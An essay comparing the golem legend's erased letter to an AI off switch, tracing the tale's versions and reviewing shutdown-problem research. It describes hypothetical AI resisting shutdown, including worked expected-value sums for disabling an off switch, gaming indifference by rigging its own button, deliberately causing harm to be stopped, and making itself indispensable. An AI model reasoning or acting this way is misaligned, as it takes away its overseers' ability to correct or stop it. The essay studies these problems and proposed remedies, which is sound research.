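# Is the golem a good analogy for AI alignment? The erased letter as an off switch

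## What the golem tales say about the erased letter

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human figure of clay or earth that sacred words bring to life. In the best-known image, the golem has the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on its forehead. Erasing the first letter, aleph, leaves *met* ("dead"), and the golem collapses. Writers on artificial intelligence compare erasing the letter to using an off switch.

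Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts and helps with correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable, goal-directed system that does useful work but neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Whether the golem helps explain these ideas depends a good deal on which version of the golem is meant. The tales span more than a thousand years and differ on how the golem stops, whether it can talk, and what happens to the person who stops it.

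### The mute man and the talking one

The Bible uses the word golem once, in Psalm 139, for an unformed body. The later legend grew from a story in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b) that does not use the word. Sefaria's *The Golem*, a collection of the main texts, includes a translation. In the story, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that he comes from the sages, and tells him to return to his dust. Rava's man has no word on his forehead, does not grow and does no harm. Zeira, who did not make him, gets rid of him with only a spoken order.

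Among the Hasidei Ashkenaz, Jewish pietists of the twelfth- and thirteenth-century Rhineland, making a golem became a rite. According to Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, they shaped a figure from unworked soil and recited long permutations of letters and numbers over it until it rose, then completed the rite by reciting the same permutations in reverse to send it back into the earth. They did not make the golem to do any work.

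The erased letter belongs to a different story, about the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, who in legend is Jeremiah's son. Most of the surviving versions date from the thirteenth century or shortly before, but Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, dates the oldest to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. He translates it, along with three later versions, in *Golems and God*. In the oldest version, the two men spend three years studying *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", a short and cryptic treatise on how God made the world out of letters. At the end of the three years, a man appears before them with the words *YHWH Elohim emet*, "the Lord God is truth", on his forehead. He is scraping away the aleph with a knife.

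Jeremiah asks him why. The golem answers with a parable about a builder so skilled that people made him their king. When others learned his trade, the people left him for them. The golem says that God made the world from this book, and that now that two men have done the same, people will desert God for them. The makers ask what they should do. He tells them to turn the letters backward, and when they do, he becomes dust and ashes.

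The first golem with a letter on its forehead talks, reasons, and erases the letter itself. It warns its makers about what the public will think of them, not about its own strength. In the two fullest versions, the erasure does not stop the golem. It goes on explaining itself after it has started erasing the aleph, and it falls apart only when its makers reverse the letters that produced it. A shorter version, from the circle of the pietist Judah he-Hasid, is closer to the popular picture. In that version the golem asks its makers to erase the letter, citing the precedent that God once killed Adam by removing a letter from his forehead, and it turns to ashes at once.

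Scholars also disagree about what the remaining letters mean. Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern study of Jewish mysticism, read the altered inscription as the sentence "God is dead" and thought it anticipated Nietzsche. Idel objects that *emet* is itself a name of God here, and that people in the parable neglect the first builder but do not kill him. On Idel's reading, "dead" refers to the golem. This seems to fit the story better, and the off-switch analogy depends on it, because on Scholem's reading erasing the letter is primarily a blasphemy and stops the golem only incidentally. Even so, this golem is an awkward model for a corrigible machine, because solving the shutdown problem requires a system that does not cause its own shutdown, and Jeremiah's golem starts to shut itself down before anyone has given it an order.

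### Elijah of Chełm

By the seventeenth century the golem had become a dangerous servant. Scholem's encyclopaedia entry, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, ties the first such legends to Elijah, rabbi of Chełm in eastern Poland, who died in 1583. The earliest known report is a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, describing the golems of the Polish Jews. The scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published it in 1674 (Gelbin 2021, *The Golem*).

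Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* quotes Arnold's description of a golem that cannot speak but understands orders. It does the housework and may not leave the house. It starts out very small and grows every day until it is bigger than anyone in the household. The household, now afraid of it, quickly erases the aleph, and the golem dissolves into clay. So in his account, erasing the letter is an ordinary precaution that normally works.

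Rabbi Elias, as Arnold calls him, waited so long to erase the letter that his golem grew too tall for him to reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his boots, expecting that it would have to bend down. (The boots are probably the rabbi's own, since Arnold has him sitting on a bench and mentions that the golem was his servant.) The golem bent, the rabbi erased the letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him.

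The golem obeys its master to the end, though retellings tend to turn the story into a rebellion. The rabbi's trick works only because the golem does what he tells it. Erasing the letter also works, but the rabbi has let the golem grow too big to switch off safely, and switching it off kills him. Arnold's letter is weaker evidence of the stories Polish Jews themselves told than its fame suggests. Arnold was a Christian writing some ninety years after Elijah's death, and Gelbin argues that Christian German authors shaped the modern golem at least as much as any Yiddish folk tradition did.

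Elijah's descendants told the story differently. The rabbi Jacob Emden, writing in the eighteenth century, says that Elijah saw the golem growing and feared it would destroy the universe, so he removed the Holy Name from its forehead and it crumbled to dust. While he was pulling the Name out, "the Golem injured him, scarring him on the face" (Leiman's translation, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*). Emden's version doesn't mention *emet*, *met* or boots, and Elijah survives.

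Popular accounts are unreliable about where this version comes from. Sapir (2023), a journal of Jewish ideas, credits the scratched face to a responsum, a written legal ruling, by Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. But the text of Ashkenazi's responsum 93, which Sefaria prints in Hebrew and English, doesn't mention a scar. It mentions Elijah's golem in half a sentence before turning to its question. Emden says he heard the story from his father, so the father probably told it and the son wrote it down. The date is also uncertain. The usual date is 1748, for a passage in Emden's memoir, *Megilat sefer (The Scroll of the Book)*, but the Posen Library, an anthology of Jewish writing, dates the memoir to about 1762–1770.

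The wording matters more than the date, because the English versions differ on what the golem did. In Leiman's translation it injures Elijah during the removal. In the one Sapir prints, it scratches him "in falling", which sounds like an accident. In Sefaria's summary the golem fights back, and in Gelbin's it slaps its maker. The old legend contains something like shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that hinders an attempt to switch a system off, only if the golem struck out rather than fell on Elijah. These versions do not settle which happened, so it would be rash to conclude much from the scratch, though later retellings make the golem's resistance explicit.

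Ashkenazi's responsum discusses whether a golem can count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten for public prayer. He decides that it cannot, based on the Talmud's story of the mute man Rava created. He argues that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the creature if it had been of any use in a minyan. Ashkenazi adds that the destruction was not bloodshed in any case, since the biblical ban covers only a person formed inside another person, and no woman had carried this one.

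In 1808 Jakob Grimm published a short note on the golem in a Romantic journal, the *Zeitung für Einsiedler*. It tells the same story as Arnold, with the daily growth, the letter, the boots and the crushed master. Grimm calls the victim "someone" instead of naming Elijah, and adds that the man let his golem grow too tall out of carelessness.

### The golem moves to Prague

None of these tales takes place in Prague. The Prague golem is attributed to Rabbi Judah Loew, known as the Maharal, who died in 1609, but the written evidence for it begins more than two centuries later. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, finds it in print by 1836 but finds no mention of it in Loew's writings, on his epitaph, or in any Hebrew book from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. The most telling omission is in a 1780 sermon by Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a Talmudist born in Prague, who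 listed famous golems, including Elijah's and one by an earlier Prague rabbi, Avigdor Kara, but did not mention Loew. Scholem thought that storytellers had transferred the legend from Elijah to Loew, probably in the second half of the eighteenth century.

The move changed how the golem stops. In 1847 Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian Jewish physician and folklorist, published a version that remained standard for sixty years, according to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*. In it, Loew makes a clay servant and puts a shem, a slip bearing the name of God, in its mouth. This golem does not grow and has no word on its forehead. It chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets, needs no food or wages, and does not answer when scolded. Every Friday, before the Sabbath begins, Loew takes the shem out, and the golem is lifeless until the Sabbath ends.

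Loew shuts the golem down each week because a servant in a Jewish house must rest on the Sabbath, not because he fears it. One Friday he forgets. The golem flies into a rage, tears down houses, throws rocks and uproots trees. People run to fetch the rabbi, but the Sabbath has begun, and its laws forbid him to destroy as well as to create. However, the Old-New Synagogue, the oldest in Prague, has not yet ushered in the Sabbath, and the rest of the city follows it on this point, so Loew may still act. He reaches the golem in time and tears the shem from its mouth, and the clay falls to pieces. Loew is unhurt and never makes another golem.

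Weisel does not explain why a missed rest day should send an obedient servant into a frenzy. Nothing in his tale suggests that the golem has misread an order, and the idea of harm through literal obedience came into the legend separately. His rabbi has a way to stop the golem that works every week as long as somebody remembers to use it. Popular summaries often combine the Prague story of the forgotten Friday with the Polish tales, where the letter and the daily growth mainly belong. In these summaries, the Prague golem rampages with *emet* on its forehead and Loew rubs out the aleph.

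The golem became the protector of the ghetto later still. The printed record suggests this, although Schäfer says Loew made it to defend against persecution. Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008) describes a golem that fetched water and chopped wood until the Polish rabbi Yudel Rosenberg published his book of stories in 1909. Rosenberg claimed to be working from an early seventeenth-century manuscript, but Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* notes that no such manuscript existed, and the stories were largely his own. In them Loew and the golem, now called Yossele, defeat a priest who keeps trying to frame the Jews of Prague for ritual murder. Leiman points out that Rosenberg's golem kills nobody, despite its later reputation as an avenger. When Loew no longer needs it, he calmly ends its life by reversing the rite that began it, much as the medieval pietists did.

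| Tale | How the golem stops | Growth, speech and obedience | Cost of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud, Sanhedrin 65b | Rabbi Zeira orders it back to dust | No growth; mute; goes where Rava sends it | None |
| Jeremiah and Ben Sira, oldest text 8th–11th century | It erases the aleph itself, then its makers reverse the letters | No growth; speaks; instructs its makers | None |
| Arnold, 1674 | The rabbi makes it bend and erases the aleph | Grows daily; mute; obeys to the end | The clay crushes the rabbi |
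| Emden, 18th century | The rabbi pulls the Name from its forehead | Grows; Emden does not mention speech | A scar on the rabbi's face |
| Grimm, 1808 | The master makes it bend and erases the first letter | Grows daily; mute; obeys to the end | The clay crushes the master |
| Weisel, 1847 | The rabbi tears the shem from its mouth | No growth; mute; obeys until the forgotten Friday | None to the rabbi, though the delay wrecks houses |
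| Rosenberg, 1909 | The rabbi reverses the rite of creation | No growth; mute; obeys | None |

In several of these traditions, the golem's remains survive after its death. Weisel's tale ends with the pieces in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue, where he says people can still see them. The idea is older than the Prague tale. Leiman quotes a rabbi writing in 1784 about a different golem, made by a Rabbi Naftali, whose dust was supposedly still in storage. Culture.pl records a similar belief about the attic of the synagogue in Chełm, which the Germans destroyed in 1940 and 1941. The Prague attic survives, but neither the builders who renovated it in 1883 nor a film crew that went up in 1984 found a golem.

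## The case that the golem fits: literal obedience and growth out of reach

Gelbin records that Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", later called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". Writers who think the golem also fits AI rely on two claims. The first is that a powerful servant does what its maker said, even when the maker meant something else. The second is that the servant gets harder to stop as it gets stronger, so an off switch that works at first may be out of reach by the time anyone needs it.

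### Getting exactly what one asked for

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the claim about literal obedience in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was writing about machines that learn, such as an IBM program that improved at checkers by playing it. He compared them to the magic in stories, which "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that an accident has killed their son, and offers them £200.

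He expects the same of a learning machine. A machine set to win a war game will win by the rules of the game, even if its own side is exterminated, unless its makers wrote survival into the definition of victory. He suspected that the United States and Russia were toying with letting such machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

One might hope that a machine able to learn would correct its mistakes. Gershom Scholem took roughly this view in June 1965, when he spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot. He had proposed calling it Golem Aleph, or "Golem No. 1", since aleph is also the Hebrew numeral one. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, whereas the new one seemed able "to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated its builders on the advance.

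Wiener's definition of learning makes this less comforting. He says a system learns when it adjusts its own method to score better on some criterion. A checkers program therefore corrects the moves that lose games, but its learning will never take into account that its owner would have preferred a friendly draw. Correcting itself also doesn't make a machine corrigible, since corrigibility is about accepting correction from people.

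Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, called the literal servant the Golem Genie. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. In their thought experiment, an unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years and will need a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe. If nobody has one ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone proposes. The genie has superpower, meaning it can reshape reality by methods people would not expect, and literalness, meaning it recognises only precise rules and ignores common sense.

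Suppose that people choose hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and tell the genie to maximize pleasure. They presumably picture happier human lives, but a literal genie counts only the pleasure. A superpowerful one doesn't need the usual means, such as better medicine or longer holidays, and human bodies are a wasteful way to produce pleasure. So it uses every available resource to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

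Rewording the instruction doesn't help much. Muehlhauser and Helm consider giving several versions to a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. If its makers tell it to maximize pleasure, and define pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, it could use drugs or surgery to add that gloss to everything people feel, or rewire people's brains so that they enjoy lying motionless on the ground. If they define pleasure as any reward signal, it could build trillions of tiny minds and maximize each one's signal. If they tell it to minimize human suffering, it could painlessly kill everybody.

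None of these outcomes requires a stupid or hostile machine. A machine able to rebuild the universe would probably know that nobody wanted this, but it could know what people meant without being built to act on it. Muehlhauser and Helm describe common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind may lack.

The example explains less well where the literalness comes from. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learned by trial and error from a reward. They assume a future machine with a utility function, a rule that gives a value to every state of the world. If somebody had to write such a rule, anything they left out would matter. Developers instead train language models on human writing, then on ratings of their answers and on tasks with checkable results. A chatbot asked to cheer someone up normally interprets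 the request as intended. Training can still produce the wrong aim, but the fault then lies in what the training rewarded, not in the wording of an order. Wiener's older version fits this case better than the genie does, because his "criterion" can be a reward as well as a sentence.

The genie also lacks the golem's best-known feature, a letter that someone can erase to stop it. Once the genie has its moral theory there is "no turning back", and it enforces that theory until the end of time. The genie parable is therefore about getting the instruction right the first time, whereas in most of the golem tales the maker gets a second chance.

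Wiener argues that people usually get what they want by checking their progress along the way, so they can turn back before it is too late. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over when he found himself "driving smack into a tree". For machine translation and medical diagnosis, he wants a human expert to step in at the intermediate stages, not just to approve the final result.

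Wiener was less impressed by failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. They are useful against a danger somebody already understands but of very little use against one nobody has recognised, so he calls them possibly necessary but not sufficient. The golem tales support his view fairly well. Arnold's Polish householders erase the letter because they know that a growing golem is dangerous. Weisel's Rabbi Loew takes out the shem every Friday for the sake of the Sabbath, with no idea that forgetting to do so once will wreck the neighbourhood.

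### When the golem became literal

Wiener illustrates literal-mindedness with "The Monkey's Paw" and Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", not with the golem. In the poem, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener mentions the golem in a passage on sorcery, which presents Loew as an inventor with an emperor for a patron, and again on the last page, where he calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". Neither passage mentions a misunderstood order or an erased letter. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Idel for golems that do exactly as told, but their example, a golem polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper, comes from a 1996 book by the comic fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett.

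One golem story would have suited all three of them. In The Jewish Chronicle's *The Golem has returned but now he's not so super*, Loew's wife Pearl, busy preparing for Passover, sends the golem to fetch water for the kitchen. She doesn't tell it when to stop, and it floods the room. In Jewish Magazine's retelling, *The Golem and the Passover Connection* (2008), she tells the golem to pour water from the bucket into the barrel, when she should have told it to fill the barrel. She can't stop it and has to run to get her husband.

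The story seems to be recent. Rosenberg's largely invented book of 1909 has a chapter on how the golem carried water for Passover, and *Golems in the New World* credits him with adding many previously unpublished details. According to Gelbin, Chaim Bloch plagiarized Rosenberg, so Bloch's 1920 collection is not independent evidence of an older tradition. In the earlier versions by Arnold, Emden, Grimm and Weisel, no golem causes trouble by taking an order too literally. On this evidence, literal obedience entered the legend about 55 years before Wiener's book.

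Some accounts link the story to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which would make it much older. The Jewish Press (2014) calls the similarities between the apprentice and the golem "stark and unmistakable". The Jewish Museum Berlin goes further, describing the poem as a direct descendant of the tale in which the rabbi's wife puts the golem to housework. The dates count against this, since Goethe's poem appeared in 1797, decades before the earliest known printed mention of Loew's golem and more than a century before Rosenberg. Gelbin traces the idea that the golem inspired Goethe to Jewish authors of the 1840s and treats the question as open, but adds that the poem was an obvious model for later golem stories. The flooded kitchen seems much more likely to have been borrowed from Goethe than the reverse. If so, Wiener's choice of the broom hardly matters, because he was probably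 using the original.

An essay in the Jewish Review of Books describes golems as dull and not much different from the brooms in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and argues that readings about runaway technology stray far from the story's clay figure. It also connects the golem's literal-mindedness with an old Christian caricature of Judaism as a religion of the letter without the spirit. That connection is a reason to use the image carefully, though it doesn't affect whether machines are literal.

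The late date doesn't make the parable less apt either. A parable is apt if it gets the mechanism right, and an order with no stopping point can flood a kitchen regardless of when the story was written. Wiener, defending a different comparison, says that rejecting an analogy without proof that it is empty is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence. The date does matter when someone presents the legend as old wisdom about powerful servants, because a story from 1909 was written in the age of machines and isn't independent evidence of what people thought before it.

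None of these tales combines literal obedience with growth out of reach, which is a more awkward problem for the analogy. The golem that floods the kitchen does not grow, and Loew stops it easily. Elijah of Chełm's golem outgrows him but never misreads an order. The Golem Genie combines great power with literalness, but it lacks the golem's off switch.

### How the letter gets out of reach

The golem's growth has an older source than its literalness, since Arnold's letter was in print by 1674. Scholem mentioned the growth in Rehovot too. The National Library of Israel reports his joke that the comparison favoured the computer, because the golem had grown during its rampage while engineers expected computers to shrink. He was right about the hardware, but height matters in the tale only because it puts the forehead out of reach, and a machine can get out of reach while getting smaller. Scholem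 ended by asking the new golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

Jeremy Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, reads the golem's growth as too much computing power. In his view, Elijah failed to allow for the power of the Name, as if somebody had wired a modern motherboard into an early Macintosh, though he did not exactly program his golem wrongly. Dauber also suggests that the problem is inherent in making a golem, because it requires the divine Name, which the maker never controlled.

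Put in steps, the argument about the switch goes like this:

1. At first the switch works. A new golem is small, and anyone in the house can reach its forehead. A developer can just as easily shut down a new AI system that nobody depends on yet.
2. The servant becomes more powerful. Arnold's golem grows every day. An AI system may gain skills, users and access to other systems.
3. The maker puts off using the switch, because the servant is useful and nothing has gone wrong. Grimm blames carelessness. In one of the versions summarised in EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)*, the golem obeys less well each time Loew uses it, and he is too proud to notice.
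4. Meanwhile the switch gets harder to reach. The golem's forehead rises above the rabbi's arm. Companies and public services reorganise their work around the AI system, and fewer people remember how to manage without it.
5. Using the switch late does damage. The letter still stops the golem, but the clay falls on the rabbi. Shutting down a system that a hospital relies on could hurt the patients.

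None of this requires the servant to have ill will. The golem bends down to take off Elijah's boots because he tells it to, and its weight kills him. In a story Wiener retells from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni that has sworn to kill whoever releases it, and he escapes by flattering it into climbing back into its jar. The fisherman and the rabbi both use a trick to bring a creature they cannot overpower within reach, but only the jinni is an enemy.

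The delay needn't be stupid, either. Suppose the golem does a day's work every day, and the rabbi can stop it safely as long as he can reach its forehead. Then the best day to erase the letter is the last day he can reach it, because stopping any earlier wastes free labour. A rabbi who knows exactly how fast the golem grows can safely wait for that day, but one who slightly underestimates its growth is crushed by the clay. The more useful the golem is, the more tempting it is to wait until close to the limit. Wiener also describes people with a less innocent motive, who like to hand dangerous decisions to a machine so that they can avoid responsibility for them.

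The comparison is least convincing at the second step. A golem grows by itself, while AI systems have become more capable largely because developers keep training new ones. The comparison makes developers look more helpless than they are because it replaces their decisions with a natural process. But it is too optimistic about how easily they can track that growth. Anyone in the house can see how tall the golem is, but developers have no such simple way to see how capable a system has become or how much other people depend on it.

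Several writers conclude that AI needs an off switch. In *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, Michael Rosen (2025) tells a version in which the golem becomes curious about its abilities and begins to defy Loew, who panics and erases the word on its forehead. Rosen considers it most important that the golem still depended on a maker "able and willing to terminate its existence". He wants "some sort of kill switch" in AI systems even if the chance of catastrophe is extremely small. As an example, he cites a 2024 proposal to modify AI chips so that regulators could disable them if someone ran them in violation of the rules. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which mentions the golem of Prague in asking how independent machines should be, is more pessimistic, predicting that confinement and safety engineering will at best delay the worst problems.

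Rosen's golems are easy to stop. His Loew erases the word without injury, and in the Polish version he quotes, the rabbi quickly overcomes the golem, which falls as a lump of dust. In Arnold's tale, the rabbi also had a kill switch and used it successfully, but he died. He had lacked a reason to use it sooner. It therefore matters who holds the switch, because a maker who profits from the servant every day is badly placed to decide when to stop it. Rosen generally prefers voluntary guidelines to regulation, but the chip proposal would give regulators the switch, and on this point the legend seems to support the proposal.

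All of this assumes that the switch works once somebody reaches it. Dauber explains that it works in the legend because the golem has "no choice but to obey its inscribed code" when the rabbi changes the word on its forehead. He points out that telling a human enemy to drop dead has no such effect.

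## The case that the golem does not fit: it has no goals to protect

If a golem has no choice but to obey, its maker's only problem is reaching its forehead to erase the letter. People who work on the shutdown problem worry more that a capable system may have a reason to keep its maker away from the switch. The traditional golem has no such reason, and apart from the ambiguous scratch on Elijah's face, nothing in the older tales looks like resistance.

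### Why a task can be reason enough

Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to a system, and that stopping early is worth 0. If the system leaves the switch alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will stop it, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the switch, which subtracts 1, it is sure to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9. A system that picks the option with the higher expected value will disable the switch.

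*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a robot with no preference between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from reaching its goal. The paper borrows an example from one of its co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

A golem in the same position gains nothing by continuing and loses nothing by stopping, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0 and disabling it is worth −1. Even a golem clever enough to guard its forehead would have no reason to do so. Arnold's golem does the housework every day, but nothing in his letter suggests that it would mind being stopped before it finished. The legend starts with a servant that works hard but has no stake in finishing the work, which is roughly what researchers studying corrigibility are trying to achieve.

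One remedy is to reward the system for stopping, but the reward has to be the right size. If a stop is worth *s*, leaving the switch alone yields 5 + *s*/2, which beats the 9 from disabling it only when *s* is above 8. But if pressing the switch also takes off 1 point, the system does better by pressing it itself when *s* is above 12. The designer therefore has to choose a value between 8 and 12, and that range shrinks towards 10 as the penalty for interfering with the switch approaches zero. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove general versions of both failures in *Corrigibility*. They add that a system that is strongly rewarded for stopping but can't reach its own switch might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

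### The four requirements

Soares and colleagues set four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. Arnold's golem, the one that crushes Rabbi Elijah, meets two of them.

| Requirement | Arnold's golem |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Met: it bends down when told to and does not resist |
| Not try to manipulate or deceive its makers | Met: the only trick in the story is the rabbi's |
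| Repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage | Not met: it gives no warning that its forehead is going out of reach |
| Preserve its makers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes | Not met: it keeps growing and does nothing to keep its forehead within reach |

The golem does well on the requirements that a goal would make difficult, and badly on the ones that could have saved Elijah.

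One of the partial solutions in *Corrigibility* has a similar weakness. Utility indifference adds a correction to the system's goals so that being stopped is always worth exactly as much to it as it expects to get by carrying on. The system then has no reason to prevent a press of the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. *Corrigibility* imagines such a system writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines halt on command takes even slightly more effort, the system won't do it, however bad the results would be in a shutdown. Elijah's golem could have knelt each morning, or pointed at the top of its head, but a creature that doesn't care whether anyone can stop it has no reason to do either. So the golem seems a better picture of this partial solution than of the original problem.

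Indifference can also go wrong in a way that doesn't appear in the golem tales. Suppose a system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Under utility indifference, it values a press of its shutdown button as highly as the score it expects if the button isn't pressed. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the system gets 10, so it values a press at 10 too. Its expected score, as it calculates it, has doubled without any change to the coin. Jeremiah's golem also starts its own shutdown, though out of concern for God's reputation.

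Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain why obedience alone wouldn't have protected Elijah. They also require the system to ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning he asks it to stop whenever letting it continue would be worse. The system must also be cautious, meaning stopping it never leaves the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Arnold's golem obeys, but it leaves its master complacent and grows until stopping it is fatal. Carey and Everitt found that no algorithm then available met all four of the 2015 requirements.

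### Stopping because the human may know better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the system a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

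Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows whether the action is good, he allows it when it is and stops it when it isn't, so waiting for his decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

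The result depends on the human's judgement. If he makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, he blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones, and waiting yields 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 0.4, this is worse than acting at once. The robot's confidence matters too. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10*e*, so an error rate above 5% is enough to make it bypass the human. In this example, waiting pays only while the human is wrong less often than the action is bad. (These sums use a fixed error rate, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

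Sometimes the robot would be right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that overestimates its own judgment would use the same reasoning to override a competent adult. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In these cases, giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less.

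A golem obeys its maker without assessing his judgement. Elijah had badly misjudged his golem's growth, and a robot playing the off-switch game might have counted that against him when he told it to bend down, but the golem bent anyway. This makes the golem safer than the robot when the maker is right to stop it, but it would obey just as readily if he were making a terrible mistake.

### Training a system not to mind when it stops

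In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes something closer to the golem's indifference. The idea is to train a system to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything the system does before it shuts down. If two runs both last an hour, the system can prefer the one that makes more money for its user. It has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however much money either would make. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so lacking a preference means choosing at random.

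That differs from valuing the two runs equally, since any small improvement to one would then break the tie. Thornley illustrates the lack of preference with ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. He wants the system to go further and keep choosing at random between runs of different lengths, however good one of them becomes.

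With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such a system acts roughly as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. In the first example, suppose tampering lowers the value of either run by 1 and makes a stop very unlikely but still possible. An ordinary system tampers, because that makes the run worth 10 more likely. Thornley's system ignores this change in likelihood. If it gives the short and long runs equal weight, leaving the switch alone yields 5 and tampering yields 4, because tampering subtracts 1 from both runs.

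The golem doesn't care about anything and works only because somebody orders it to, whereas Thornley wants a system that cares about its work and is indifferent only about when it stops. He even argues that a system with bad aims, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would still allow shutdown. But his proposal covers only shutdown, not the repair of safety measures. Since such a system won't give anything up to make a stop less likely, it presumably won't give anything up to make one more likely either, so it might well let its off switch drift out of reach, as the golem's forehead did.

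In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for this. Their simpler agents collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown and so lengthens the run. An agent plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier runs, and its reward for a coin is smaller the more often it has already chosen that run length. Because it can't remember which lengths it has chosen, its best policy is to pick one at random and then collect the most valuable coins it can in that time.

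On grids they had not seen in training, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for neutrality (how evenly they chose between lengths) and for usefulness (the share of the available coins they collected, given the length chosen). A language model that picked from written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. According to an online summary, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the trained agents were significantly less likely in unfamiliar tests to give something up to influence when they shut down. These are toy tasks, but the results suggest that developers can train something like a golem's indifference into a system that still pursues a goal.

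### Does a goal really lead to resistance?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that the theory shows they would do so when the result would be catastrophic. The numerical example gives the system a single goal. A real system may have several, including respect for what people want, and staying on could serve one and damage another. Anyone who predicts resistance therefore has to say something about the system's goals and how much weight each carries.

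A request to stop can also change what a system prefers to do. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An AI system might similarly take a request to stop as a warning. Suppose the system in the first example concludes from the request that finishing has a 20% chance of causing damage worth −100. Finishing is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so stopping, at 0, is better. The request has this effect only if the system counts the damage as bad, and Thorstad thinks that those who expect catastrophe have assumed too quickly that it wouldn't. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but still won't try to eat him.

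Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of those rewards favour avoiding shutdown. He replies that training carries over to new cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about not stealing an unattended albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of what it will actually do.

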